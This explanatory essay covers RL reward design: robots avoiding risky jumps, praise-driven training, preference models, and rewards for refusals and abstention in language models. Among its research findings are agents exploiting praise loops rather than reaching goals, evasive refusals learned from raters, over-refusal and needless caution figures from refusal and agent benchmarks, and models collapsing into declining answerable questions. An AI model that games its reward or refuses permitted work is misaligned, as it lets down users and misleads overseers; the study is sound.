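Suppose a jump succeeds half the time, the break-even probability is 0.4, and each of many robots makes three trial jumps. A robot gives up for good if fewer than 40 percent of its jumps succeed. Half of the robots will succeed at most once and give up, although jumping is worthwhile. If the jump succeeded only 30 percent of the time, about 22 percent of the robots would continue when they should stop, but further falls would soon correct them. Robots that give up too early never jump again, so they have no chance to correct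 their mistake. With 20 trial jumps, only 13 percent would wrongly give up on the better jump, but every robot facing the worse one would also have to make 20 attempts. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes a learner persist longer with poor options.

A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving up on it completely, just by sampling it less after bad results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimate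 averages −0.14, and 59 percent of final estimates are negative. The bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, so a hazardous step with large gains and losses is underestimated more than a steady one with the same average payoff.

Neural networks complicate this account, because training on one situation can change behaviour in another. Saunders and colleagues found this in Pong, where they penalised an agent for moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen. The agent mastered the game, but its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The forbidden moves stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action choice, which they took as strong evidence that the network was forgetting the penalty. Such drift could lead a policy to retry a jump it had wrongly abandoned, but it also means that a policy that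 has learned to avoid a real danger may need occasional retraining on it.

A policy can also fail to learn a hard step because it finds an easier success first. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze with a reward of 0.5 at a nearby exit and 1 at a harder one. If failed attempts at the harder exit earn nothing, trying for it has the higher expected reward once the agent succeeds more than half the time. An untrained agent mostly finds the easy exit, and each success there makes it less likely to explore the other route.

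The ROSA method trains a second agent to decide where to add shaping rewards, which take a form that doesn't change which policy is best. The second agent learned to place rewards along the route to the harder exit. Partway through training, the first agent began to reach the easy exit less often and the harder one more often.

### Starting next to the hard step

A trainer can give a policy more practice at the difficult part by starting some episodes just before it, as Popov and colleagues did when they put the brick in the gripper. With a language model, the trainer can supply the beginning of a solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this in *POPE*, using math problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a known solution, usually written by a person, from which the model could succeed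 at least once. They then trained on an equal mix of problems with and without this help.

The model learned to solve about 10 percent more of the hard problems without help than it did with standard training. Its single-attempt success rate on recent competition problems rose from 48 percent before training to 58 percent. The researchers think the benefit carries over to problems solved without help because the model often goes back over the supplied steps and so learns to succeed from positions it can reach alone. When they tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the supplied steps, it solved more problems with help but fewer without it.

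Starting the robot at the edge of the gap gives it many more jumps per hour of training, but it does not change the incentive. If the program gives a reward of 0.3 for finishing at the edge, a robot that starts there can get it by standing still. The designer should remove that reward from episodes that begin at the edge, so that even a very unreliable jump is better than waiting. The policy will also need episodes from the original start, or it may learn to jump without learning to reach the gap.

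### Easier tasks first

Verma describes a training run in which the model could not do the task, so every group was an all-fail group and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Verma's remedy included an easier task and a *curriculum*, which raises the difficulty gradually.

The easier tasks have to require the same skill as the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh found this with the star-shaped graphs on which step-by-step rewards had failed. When they mixed the original graphs with an equal number that had only five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the larger ones with reward only for correct answers. Two other mixtures failed. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the large graphs before answering. When their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking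 on the large graphs. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and failed the rest. A designer watching only the average reward might have mistaken this for steady progress.

Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems could even impair learning on hard ones. When they added 256 easier mathematics problems to 256 hard ones, the model at first solved more of the hard set but then levelled off below the level it reached when trained on the hard set alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving answers that already earn reward at the expense of those that do not. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one interfered much less.

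These results are compatible, because the five-by-five graphs needed the same search procedure as the larger ones, while a random set of easier mathematics problems may not need the same methods as the harder ones. Both experiments used small models, and a larger model might transfer skills between less similar tasks. Tracking the success rate on the hard tasks separately would reveal the problem in either case.

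### Exploration bonuses

Another approach is to reward the agent for trying new things. Qu and colleagues tested an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a model for choosing each next word or symbol less predictably. The bonus made hardly any additional hard problems solvable, and the model's output became increasingly random. Allowing larger updates towards rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts lowered performance further, because this objective also needs some initial successes. Prakash and Buvanesh saw a similar objective fail on their graphs, where the model began repeating the same characters.

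Random variation is a poor way to find a long sequence of correct steps, and on a hazardous step it also causes failures, as it did beside the cliff. A *novelty bonus* is more directed because it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but it can still lead the agent to the wrong ones. Mguni and colleagues built a maze with a large area that contained no reward, and an agent with a novelty bonus spent its effort exploring that area. ROSA learned to ignore it. However, ROSA penalizes its second agent for each decision to start adding rewards, and the researchers had to tune that penalty for each task.

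A novelty bonus also doesn't make a familiar hazard attractive. If a robot has stood at the edge of the gap a thousand times and fallen in a hundred times, only the far side is still new to it. The robot must clear the gap to collect that bonus.

### Withdrawing partial credit

If credit for the easy part makes an agent avoid the hard part, the designer can withdraw that credit once the agent has learned the easy part. For the robot that forfeits its 0.3 in a fall, lowering the credit to 0.05 lowers the break-even probability to 0.05. A robot that succeeds one time in ten then gains by jumping, though a beginner still does not.

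It is difficult to time the withdrawal of the credit. If the designer withdraws it before the robot ever delivers a parcel, all rewards become zero and training has nothing to reinforce. With GRPO, reducing the credit gradually may also have no effect until it reaches zero, because the size of the credit cancels out in any group without a delivery. It is safer to let the robot keep the credit after a fall, or to also start episodes at the edge when withdrawing the credit, so that some deliveries occur before it disappears.

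This remedy has been tested less than the others, and the closest evidence is indirect. In ROSA, a second agent designs rewards for the first. The second agent receives a bonus when the first visits a rarely seen state, and the bonus shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate. In tests on a simple grid, ROSA worked better with a strong bonus than with a weak one, and even with no bonus it beat the same learning algorithm without ROSA. But the fading bonus went to the agent that designs the rewards, so the experiment does not show what happens when a designer withdraws credit directly from the agent that has to jump.

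## How human feedback scores unfinished behaviour

In most of the examples so far, a designer or a game set the rewards in advance. When a person scores the agent instead, nobody writes down how much each part of the task is worth, and the person often has to judge unfinished behaviour.

### Why praise can keep an agent from the goal

In one kind of training, a person watches the agent live and presses one key for praise and another for blame. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) found that people praise far more than they blame. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly praise.

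An agent that adds up this praise like any other reward can often find a loop with positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. Without discounting, no reward at the goal can match an endless circuit. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 points per step is worth 50 points. If each key press is worth one point, the trainer would have to press the praise key more than fifty times at the goal to make finishing the better choice.

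To test this, Knox and Stone used the records of 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car. For each person, they fitted a model that predicted the person's praise or blame for any action. They then trained new agents on these predictions with discount factors from 0 to 1. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With a factor of 0.99, 18 models led to that result. Yet for every trainer, the agent with a factor of 1 collected more predicted praise than the agent with a factor of 0. The failing agents often did well early in training and then quickly got worse, so a short test run could have missed the problem.

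The 19 people had trained agents that responded only to immediate praise, and they might have treated a more far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore each trained an agent with one of five discount factors, live in a 30-square maze whose goal was 19 steps from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 fitted models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from people who had given mostly blame. Trainers whose agents never reached the goal had given more praise relative to blame than successful trainers in the same group. One participant said that only the punishment key seemed to work.

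### Two ways to remove the circuits

The simplest fix is to set the discount factor to 0. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected immediate praise, and a circuit has no special value because the agent never adds up future praise. The drawback is that the agent learns which action to take in each square without learning the goal of the task.

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tried another fix. When the agent reached the goal, they moved it back to the start and had the learning algorithm credit the praise that followed to reaching the goal, so finishing led to more praise instead of ending it. Agents with discount factors of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 then did about as well as agents with a factor of 0, and the most far-sighted agents, those with a factor of 0.99, learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the shortest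 route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor.

This fix removes the general advantage of keeping the episode going, but it can't correct misplaced praise. In a task that never ends, a far-sighted agent does best by maximising its average reward per step. If the 19-step route earns 8 points, it averages 0.42 per step, so the agent still does better on a small circuit that averages 0.5.

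The fix also needs an agent that plans well. The algorithm in these tests recalculated the value of every square about forty times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone switched to a version that mostly updated squares near the agent, the average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272. They suspect that praise raised the value of nearby squares while distant ones stayed at zero, so the agent kept returning to familiar places. A robot praised only on the near side of a gap would have the same bias against the far side.

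A trainer in the original maze could also get the agent to the goal by giving only blame, since reaching the goal was the only way to end the blame. Knox and Stone then tested a maze with a black pit closer to the start than the goal was, where constant blame would drive the agent into the pit. When episodes in this maze ended at the goal or the pit, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one, probably because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

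### Praise as a message

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) studied why people give feedback that rewards going in circles in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. Each person saw 24 separate moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. For 36 of the 39, a dog would gain points overall by following the path most of the way and then returning to the start through the garden. This lap has four steps that trainers tend to praise and two that they tend to punish, and its total score averaged 1.20 points.

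Seventeen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any step onto the path, even away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. Only one person's responses looked like incentives for a dog trying to get as much reward as possible.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) concluded that people use praise to tell a learner which action is right. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 of the 39 trainers said it would, so most of them hadn't simply overlooked the value of the lap to a dog that wanted praise.

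A learner can use such messages by treating them as evidence. It starts with a set of policies π that the trainer might want and updates the probability of each:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

The trainer responds to action a₁ in state s₁ with feedback f₁. If f₁ is praise for walking to the edge of a gap, every policy that includes this step becomes more probable. The learner gains nothing by repeating the step, because it isn't trying to accumulate praise.

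In three experiments, Ho and colleagues then had 540 people train learners live. Some learners added up rewards, and others treated each response as evidence. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went into the house. The reward-adding learners often stayed outside and collected praise. Their trainers could have fixed this by praising intermediate steps less, but they didn't reduce this praise any more than the other trainers did. In one experiment, they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead. In simulations, a trainer who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden could teach every type of learner.

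People slowly reduce their praise as a learner improves. After a dog had performed perfectly for two days of the game, the lap through the garden still earned 0.67 points on average. After seven perfect days, it earned about 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero.

A designer can also change the reward value assigned to each feedback key. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox discusses a reward that gives 0 for each step towards a goal and −1 for any other step, so every detour lowers the total. Knox still considers this reward misaligned, because it depends on the designer's belief about which steps lead to the goal and is wrong if the goal moves.

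### Fitting a reward to short clips

The method of Christiano and colleagues replaces key presses with choices between two short clips. To fit the reward model, the trainer adds up its predicted rewards for the steps in each clip, which gives the totals R₁ and R₂, and converts the difference into a probability:

P(rater chooses clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a clip's probability to 0.73. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a one-point lead, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the leading clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

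Only the difference between the clips' total rewards matters, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices when the clips are equally long. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that rewards of −1 and +1 per step until the goal therefore predict the same choices, although +1 would teach the agent never to reach the goal. Such comparisons can't determine the size or even the sign of the per-step rewards that caused lingering and early endings in the previous section. Many researchers give all episodes the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Without that or another correction, this method failed catastrophically in Knox and colleagues' grid worlds.

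Christiano and colleagues found another problem when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training and didn't update the reward model as the policy improved. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A program made the comparisons using the game's real score, so human error was not the cause. A more likely explanation is that an untrained agent loses nearly every point, so early clips show many missed balls and little scoring. A designer who wants a policy to attempt a hard step needs comparisons that include such attempts, and may have to keep collecting them throughout training.

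### Two models of what a rater compares

The formula above assumes that raters compare the total reward inside each clip, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. But a clip may end before a good decision leads to reward. They instead propose a model in which raters compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Let V(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if it takes action a first. For a clip with states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, without discounting:

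- partial return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …
- regret = [V(s₀) − Q(s₀, a₀)] + [V(s₁) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + …

Each term of the regret is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The probability that a rater chooses clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a gap. It loses 1 point each second and 1 more if it jumps. It clears the gap with probability 0.8 and then makes a delivery, earning 10 points after all remaining penalties. A fall ends the episode with no further reward. The expected future reward is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8 points in mid-air and 8 − 2 = 6 points at the edge. One clip shows the robot waiting for one second, and the other shows it jumping but ends while it is still in the air.

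| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Chosen if raters compare partial return | Chosen if raters compare regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the edge | −1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Jumps, still in the air | −2 | 0 | 27% | 73% |

The gap in regret is small because the robot can still jump a second later. In a clip of one or two seconds, a brief hesitation looks the same as permanent avoidance. Five seconds of waiting would have a regret of 5, and a rater comparing regret would prefer it to five seconds of the best behaviour less than 1 percent of the time.

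If the clip runs a moment longer and shows the robot falling, the regret is still 0, because jumping was the right decision. A rater who judges by results might instead compare the robot's prospects at the start with what it ended up with. The shortfall would be 6 − (−2 + 0) = 8, and the rater would choose the jump less than one time in a thousand.

Partial return can also score reckless behaviour higher than safe behaviour. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it crashes, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return. The two models predict the same choices when both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and nothing is random. Longer clips therefore reduce the problem, though each comparison then takes more of the rater's time.

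### Which model fits people

Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models on choices by online workers, who compared clips from a delivery task on a grid of roads. Reaching the destination scored 50 points, and running into a sheep scored −50. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and rewards fitted with the regret model led to policies that better matched what people wanted.

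The delivery experiment is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading. It is weaker evidence about hazardous steps. Each action in the task was certain to have the same result each time, so the experiment can't show whether raters forgive a hazardous step that was sensible to try but failed.

Another example from Knox and colleagues shows why it matters whether raters compare outcomes or decisions. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning W points and losing 10. The risk is worth taking if W is above 10. A perfectly consistent rater who compares outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether W is 9 or 11. The designer therefore cannot learn from any number of these comparisons whether the agent should take the risk. A rater who compares decisions would prefer even the losing clip to the safe one when W is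 11. Inconsistent raters can help, because how often they disagree about a pair of clips gives some information about the size of the difference between the two outcomes.

### Assuming the wrong model

If raters compare regret but the designer assumes they compare partial return, the fitted reward for each step approximates Q(s, a) − V(s), called the *optimal advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. It may not be serious, because the optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The best policy therefore still has the highest total, and no loop can accumulate positive reward.

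However, the fitted values may all be too high by some constant. Waiting at the gap has an optimal advantage of −1 per second, so an error of more than +1 per second would reward the robot for standing there forever. The constant doesn't affect an agent that always takes the action with the highest fitted value and doesn't add up future values. This is the same fix as using a discount factor of 0 for live praise, and it works for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues' trainers were also mostly marking actions as right or wrong, and problems arose when a learner added up the marks.

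The opposite mistake could cause avoidance directly. Suppose raters compare partial return and choose the waiting robot 73 percent of the time. A designer who also assumes partial return can still recover a useful reward, because other clips will show that deliveries are worth a lot, but one who assumes regret would conclude that waiting was the better decision. A designer who assumes regret can reach the same conclusion if raters compare decisions but wrongly believe that the robot can't clear the gap. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

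According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partial return remains attractive because it makes a reward easier to learn. Fitting regret requires estimating the best achievable return again whenever the reward model changes. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method, avoids this by learning a policy directly from people's choices. The 2025 paper also cites a 2024 finding that the main method of fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be derived by assuming either partial return or regret. Raters of language models usually compare whole responses, so they rarely have to guess how an unfinished one would end. They may still prefer a refusal or a hedged answer to a flawed attempt.

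The 2025 paper is about getting raters to judge more as the designer's model assumes they do. Knox and colleagues had suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the choice. For a hazardous step, a designer who assumes that raters judge by regret could tell them how often the robot clears the gap and ask which robot made the better decision.

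## Partial credit for refusals, admissions of ignorance and rubric items

A language model can nearly always avoid the hard part of a request by refusing, saying that it doesn't know, or writing at length about the easy parts. Sometimes these are the right replies, so a designer can't simply score them as failures. The designer has to decide how much reward to give them compared with a good attempt and a bad one.

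### Refusals

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests during harmlessness training, and that their assistant had learned to be evasive. "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so a rater who judges only harm has no reason to mark it down.

Many later models learned to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this failed in o3, an OpenAI model. o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the researchers asked for the same facts in more suspicious-sounding words.

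For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it scores the content of the reply instead of the decision to refuse. For requests that raise a safety question, the reward is

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for doing what the user asked, or for explaining why the model can't and offering safe alternatives.

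The next table uses invented scores to compare this product with a simple average of h and s, for a request with both harmless and dangerous uses.

| Reply | h | s | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| General guidance without dangerous details | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

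A bare refusal earns more than half of the maximum under the average because it is perfectly safe, but it earns almost nothing under the product. General guidance has the highest score in both columns.

The product still leaves some reason to avoid a full answer. Suppose the safety grader wrongly gives some full answers to a harmless request a score of 0. If a full answer would otherwise earn 1 and a bare refusal earns 0.1, answering has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts more than 10 percent of full answers. If a refusal with alternatives earns 0.5, the grader must accept more than half. Credit for alternatives makes refusals more useful, but it can also encourage unnecessary ones unless the helpfulness grader marks them down.

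Yuan and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the versions identically except for safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on the new reward was slightly more helpful on harmless requests and safer on ambiguous ones. On malicious requests it was about as safe overall, though slightly less safe in the illicit behavior category, and it scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. That last gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a suitable alternative up to 3.

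Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained version's. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, although those models differ in much more than safety training. Among replies to biology prompts that broke the policy, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's risked moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

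*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the model's boundary between answering and refusing, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Despite this work, models in 2026 still refuse many legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested them on prompts about biological research and found that they refused 30.2 percent overall and only partly complied with another 15.8 percent. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of these and 51.9 percent of borderline prompts, whereas a model that judged risk well would refuse borderline prompts more often.

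Some of these refusals may not come from the reward. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's own refusals from those of a classifier that the provider runs alongside it. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. Changing the model's reward could affect only the 6.2 percent. Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. For GPT-5 mini, a program that looked for typical opening phrases counted refusals on 32.8 percent of prompts, while a judge that assessed the replies counted 20.9 percent. The model often began with such a phrase and then answered anyway.

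Agents show a similar imbalance. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to proceed with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back. Nearly half of the scenarios were designed to expose needless caution, so the first figure is not an estimate for everyday work. The imbalance might also be reasonable if a wrong action does far more damage than a delay.

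### When "I don't know" earns more than an answer

For factual questions, a designer can calculate how much caution a reward encourages. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −w and "I don't know" earns a. By the break-even formula, a model that is right with probability p then gains by answering when

p > (a + w) / (1 + w).

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of the other 40. If it maximizes its expected reward, the scoring rule alone determines what it does.

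| Scoring rule | Answers when p is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, a = 0 | 0 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| w = 1, a = 0 | 0.5 | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| w = 4, a = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The model guesses under the first rule, because even a 20 percent chance of earning credit is better than no chance. Under the third, it says "I don't know" even on the easier questions, because that earns 0.5 points while an answer earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. It therefore withholds 48 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. That might be the right choice for some medical questions, but a designer should make it deliberately.

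In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first rule helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, can give that answer some credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They conclude that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

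The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". With this penalty, the formula gives a break-even probability of t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and 0.9 needs 9. If the test doesn't state the threshold, a model with 60 percent confidence has no basis for deciding whether to answer, and the ranking of cautious and bold models depends on a penalty missing from their instructions. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

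AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, already uses w = 1 and a = 0. When it appeared in 2025, nearly all the leading models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by not answering any questions. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page listed GPT-6 Astra's 44 out of 100 as the best score.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In the firm's tests in October and November 2026, the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that always says "I don't know" would score a perfect 0, and in September a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A designer should therefore also look at the share of right answers.

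### What happens when models train on these rules

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, under two reward schemes. In the first, a right answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned −1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with access to retrieved documents then answered 60.3 percent of the questions correctly and 39.5 percent incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. When "I don't know" earned 0 instead, right answers fell to 56.6 percent and wrong answers to 19.4 percent.

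The researchers also varied the reward for "I don't know" while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. The break-even probabilities below come from the formula, and the share of right answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
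| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 increased the share of such answers by 8.6 percentage points, and almost all of these replaced wrong answers. Raising it again to 0.5 added 9.7 points, but 6.1 of these replaced right answers. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because the second change should make the model abstain on questions where it is right between half and three quarters of the time. Whether that is too much abstention depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

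*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows that a trained model may decline fewer questions than its reward encourages. The reward is 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model that only maximized reward would answer only when certain. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2 percent of the questions in one test and 27.5 percent in another. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, respectively.

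Training can also make a model decline far more questions than the reward justifies. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on everyday factual questions with the same three reward values, 1, 0 and −1, that had worked well in *TruthRL*. Llama 3.1's wrong answers fell from 55.3 to 11.5 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 38.7 to 34.9 percent. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, ended up declining 83 percent of the questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0 to 11.9 percent. With the smallest training batches, a model quickly came to answer "I don't know" to every question. Every attempt in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

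Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups, common early in training, that contain only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. In such a group, "I don't know" always gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to decline before it has learned which questions it could answer. Reducing the reward for "I don't know" doesn't help as long as it stays above the reward for a wrong answer, because GRPO cancels the size of the difference.

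Their remedy makes the reward for "I don't know" depend on the model's attempts at the same question. The response gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt in the group is right, and 1 if none is. They first train on a mixture of this rule and a simple right-or-wrong reward, then on this rule alone. After both stages, Llama 3.1 gave 42.7 percent right answers and 16.7 percent wrong ones. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether. It never relearned to say it in the second stage, because none of its attempts included that response, so training could not reinforce it.

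This rule also encourages more guessing than it may seem to. In a group of eight where the other seven attempts all answer, "I don't know" earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right exceeds about 20 percent. Larger groups lower that threshold. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the attempts in a group to estimate the model's confidence, and adjusts the reward for abstaining accordingly. This method beat the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets while preserving accuracy.

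### Silence on questions the model can answer

Some of the lost answers are to questions the model knows well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose the model has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10 percent chance on the other half. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining earns 0. Answering everything then averages −1.375 points per question, which is worse than declining everything, while answering only the easy half averages 0.375. If the model can't yet distinguish the two kinds of question well, training lowers its general tendency to answer, and it stops answering the easy questions too.

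Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues proved that, in their setting, both this pull and the effect of the reward shrink towards zero as the chance of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a designer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

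They tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 held-out questions that it could answer well. Within ten training updates, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions in a control run, the probability stayed at 1.000. A version with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten updates and began to recover only after more than 6,000 updates, though they ran this only once.

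The experiment shows that this collapse can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses reward, and the model had to signal a refusal with its first word. *TruthRL* may have avoided the problem because its model could answer more of its training questions, or because its penalty was milder. Before training, designers can check whether answering everything would lose reward by scoring the untrained model on their questions. An average score below zero indicates a real risk of collapse.

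GRPO also changes the confidence threshold for answering. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure. But in a group of eight with one answer and seven admissions of ignorance, a right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, regardless of the size of the penalty. When answers are this rare, training encourages them whenever the model is right more than half the time.

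Che and colleagues recommend removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The second part is highest on average when c matches the model's true chance of being right. The designer chooses a threshold after training and shows users only answers with c above it, so changing the threshold doesn't require retraining.

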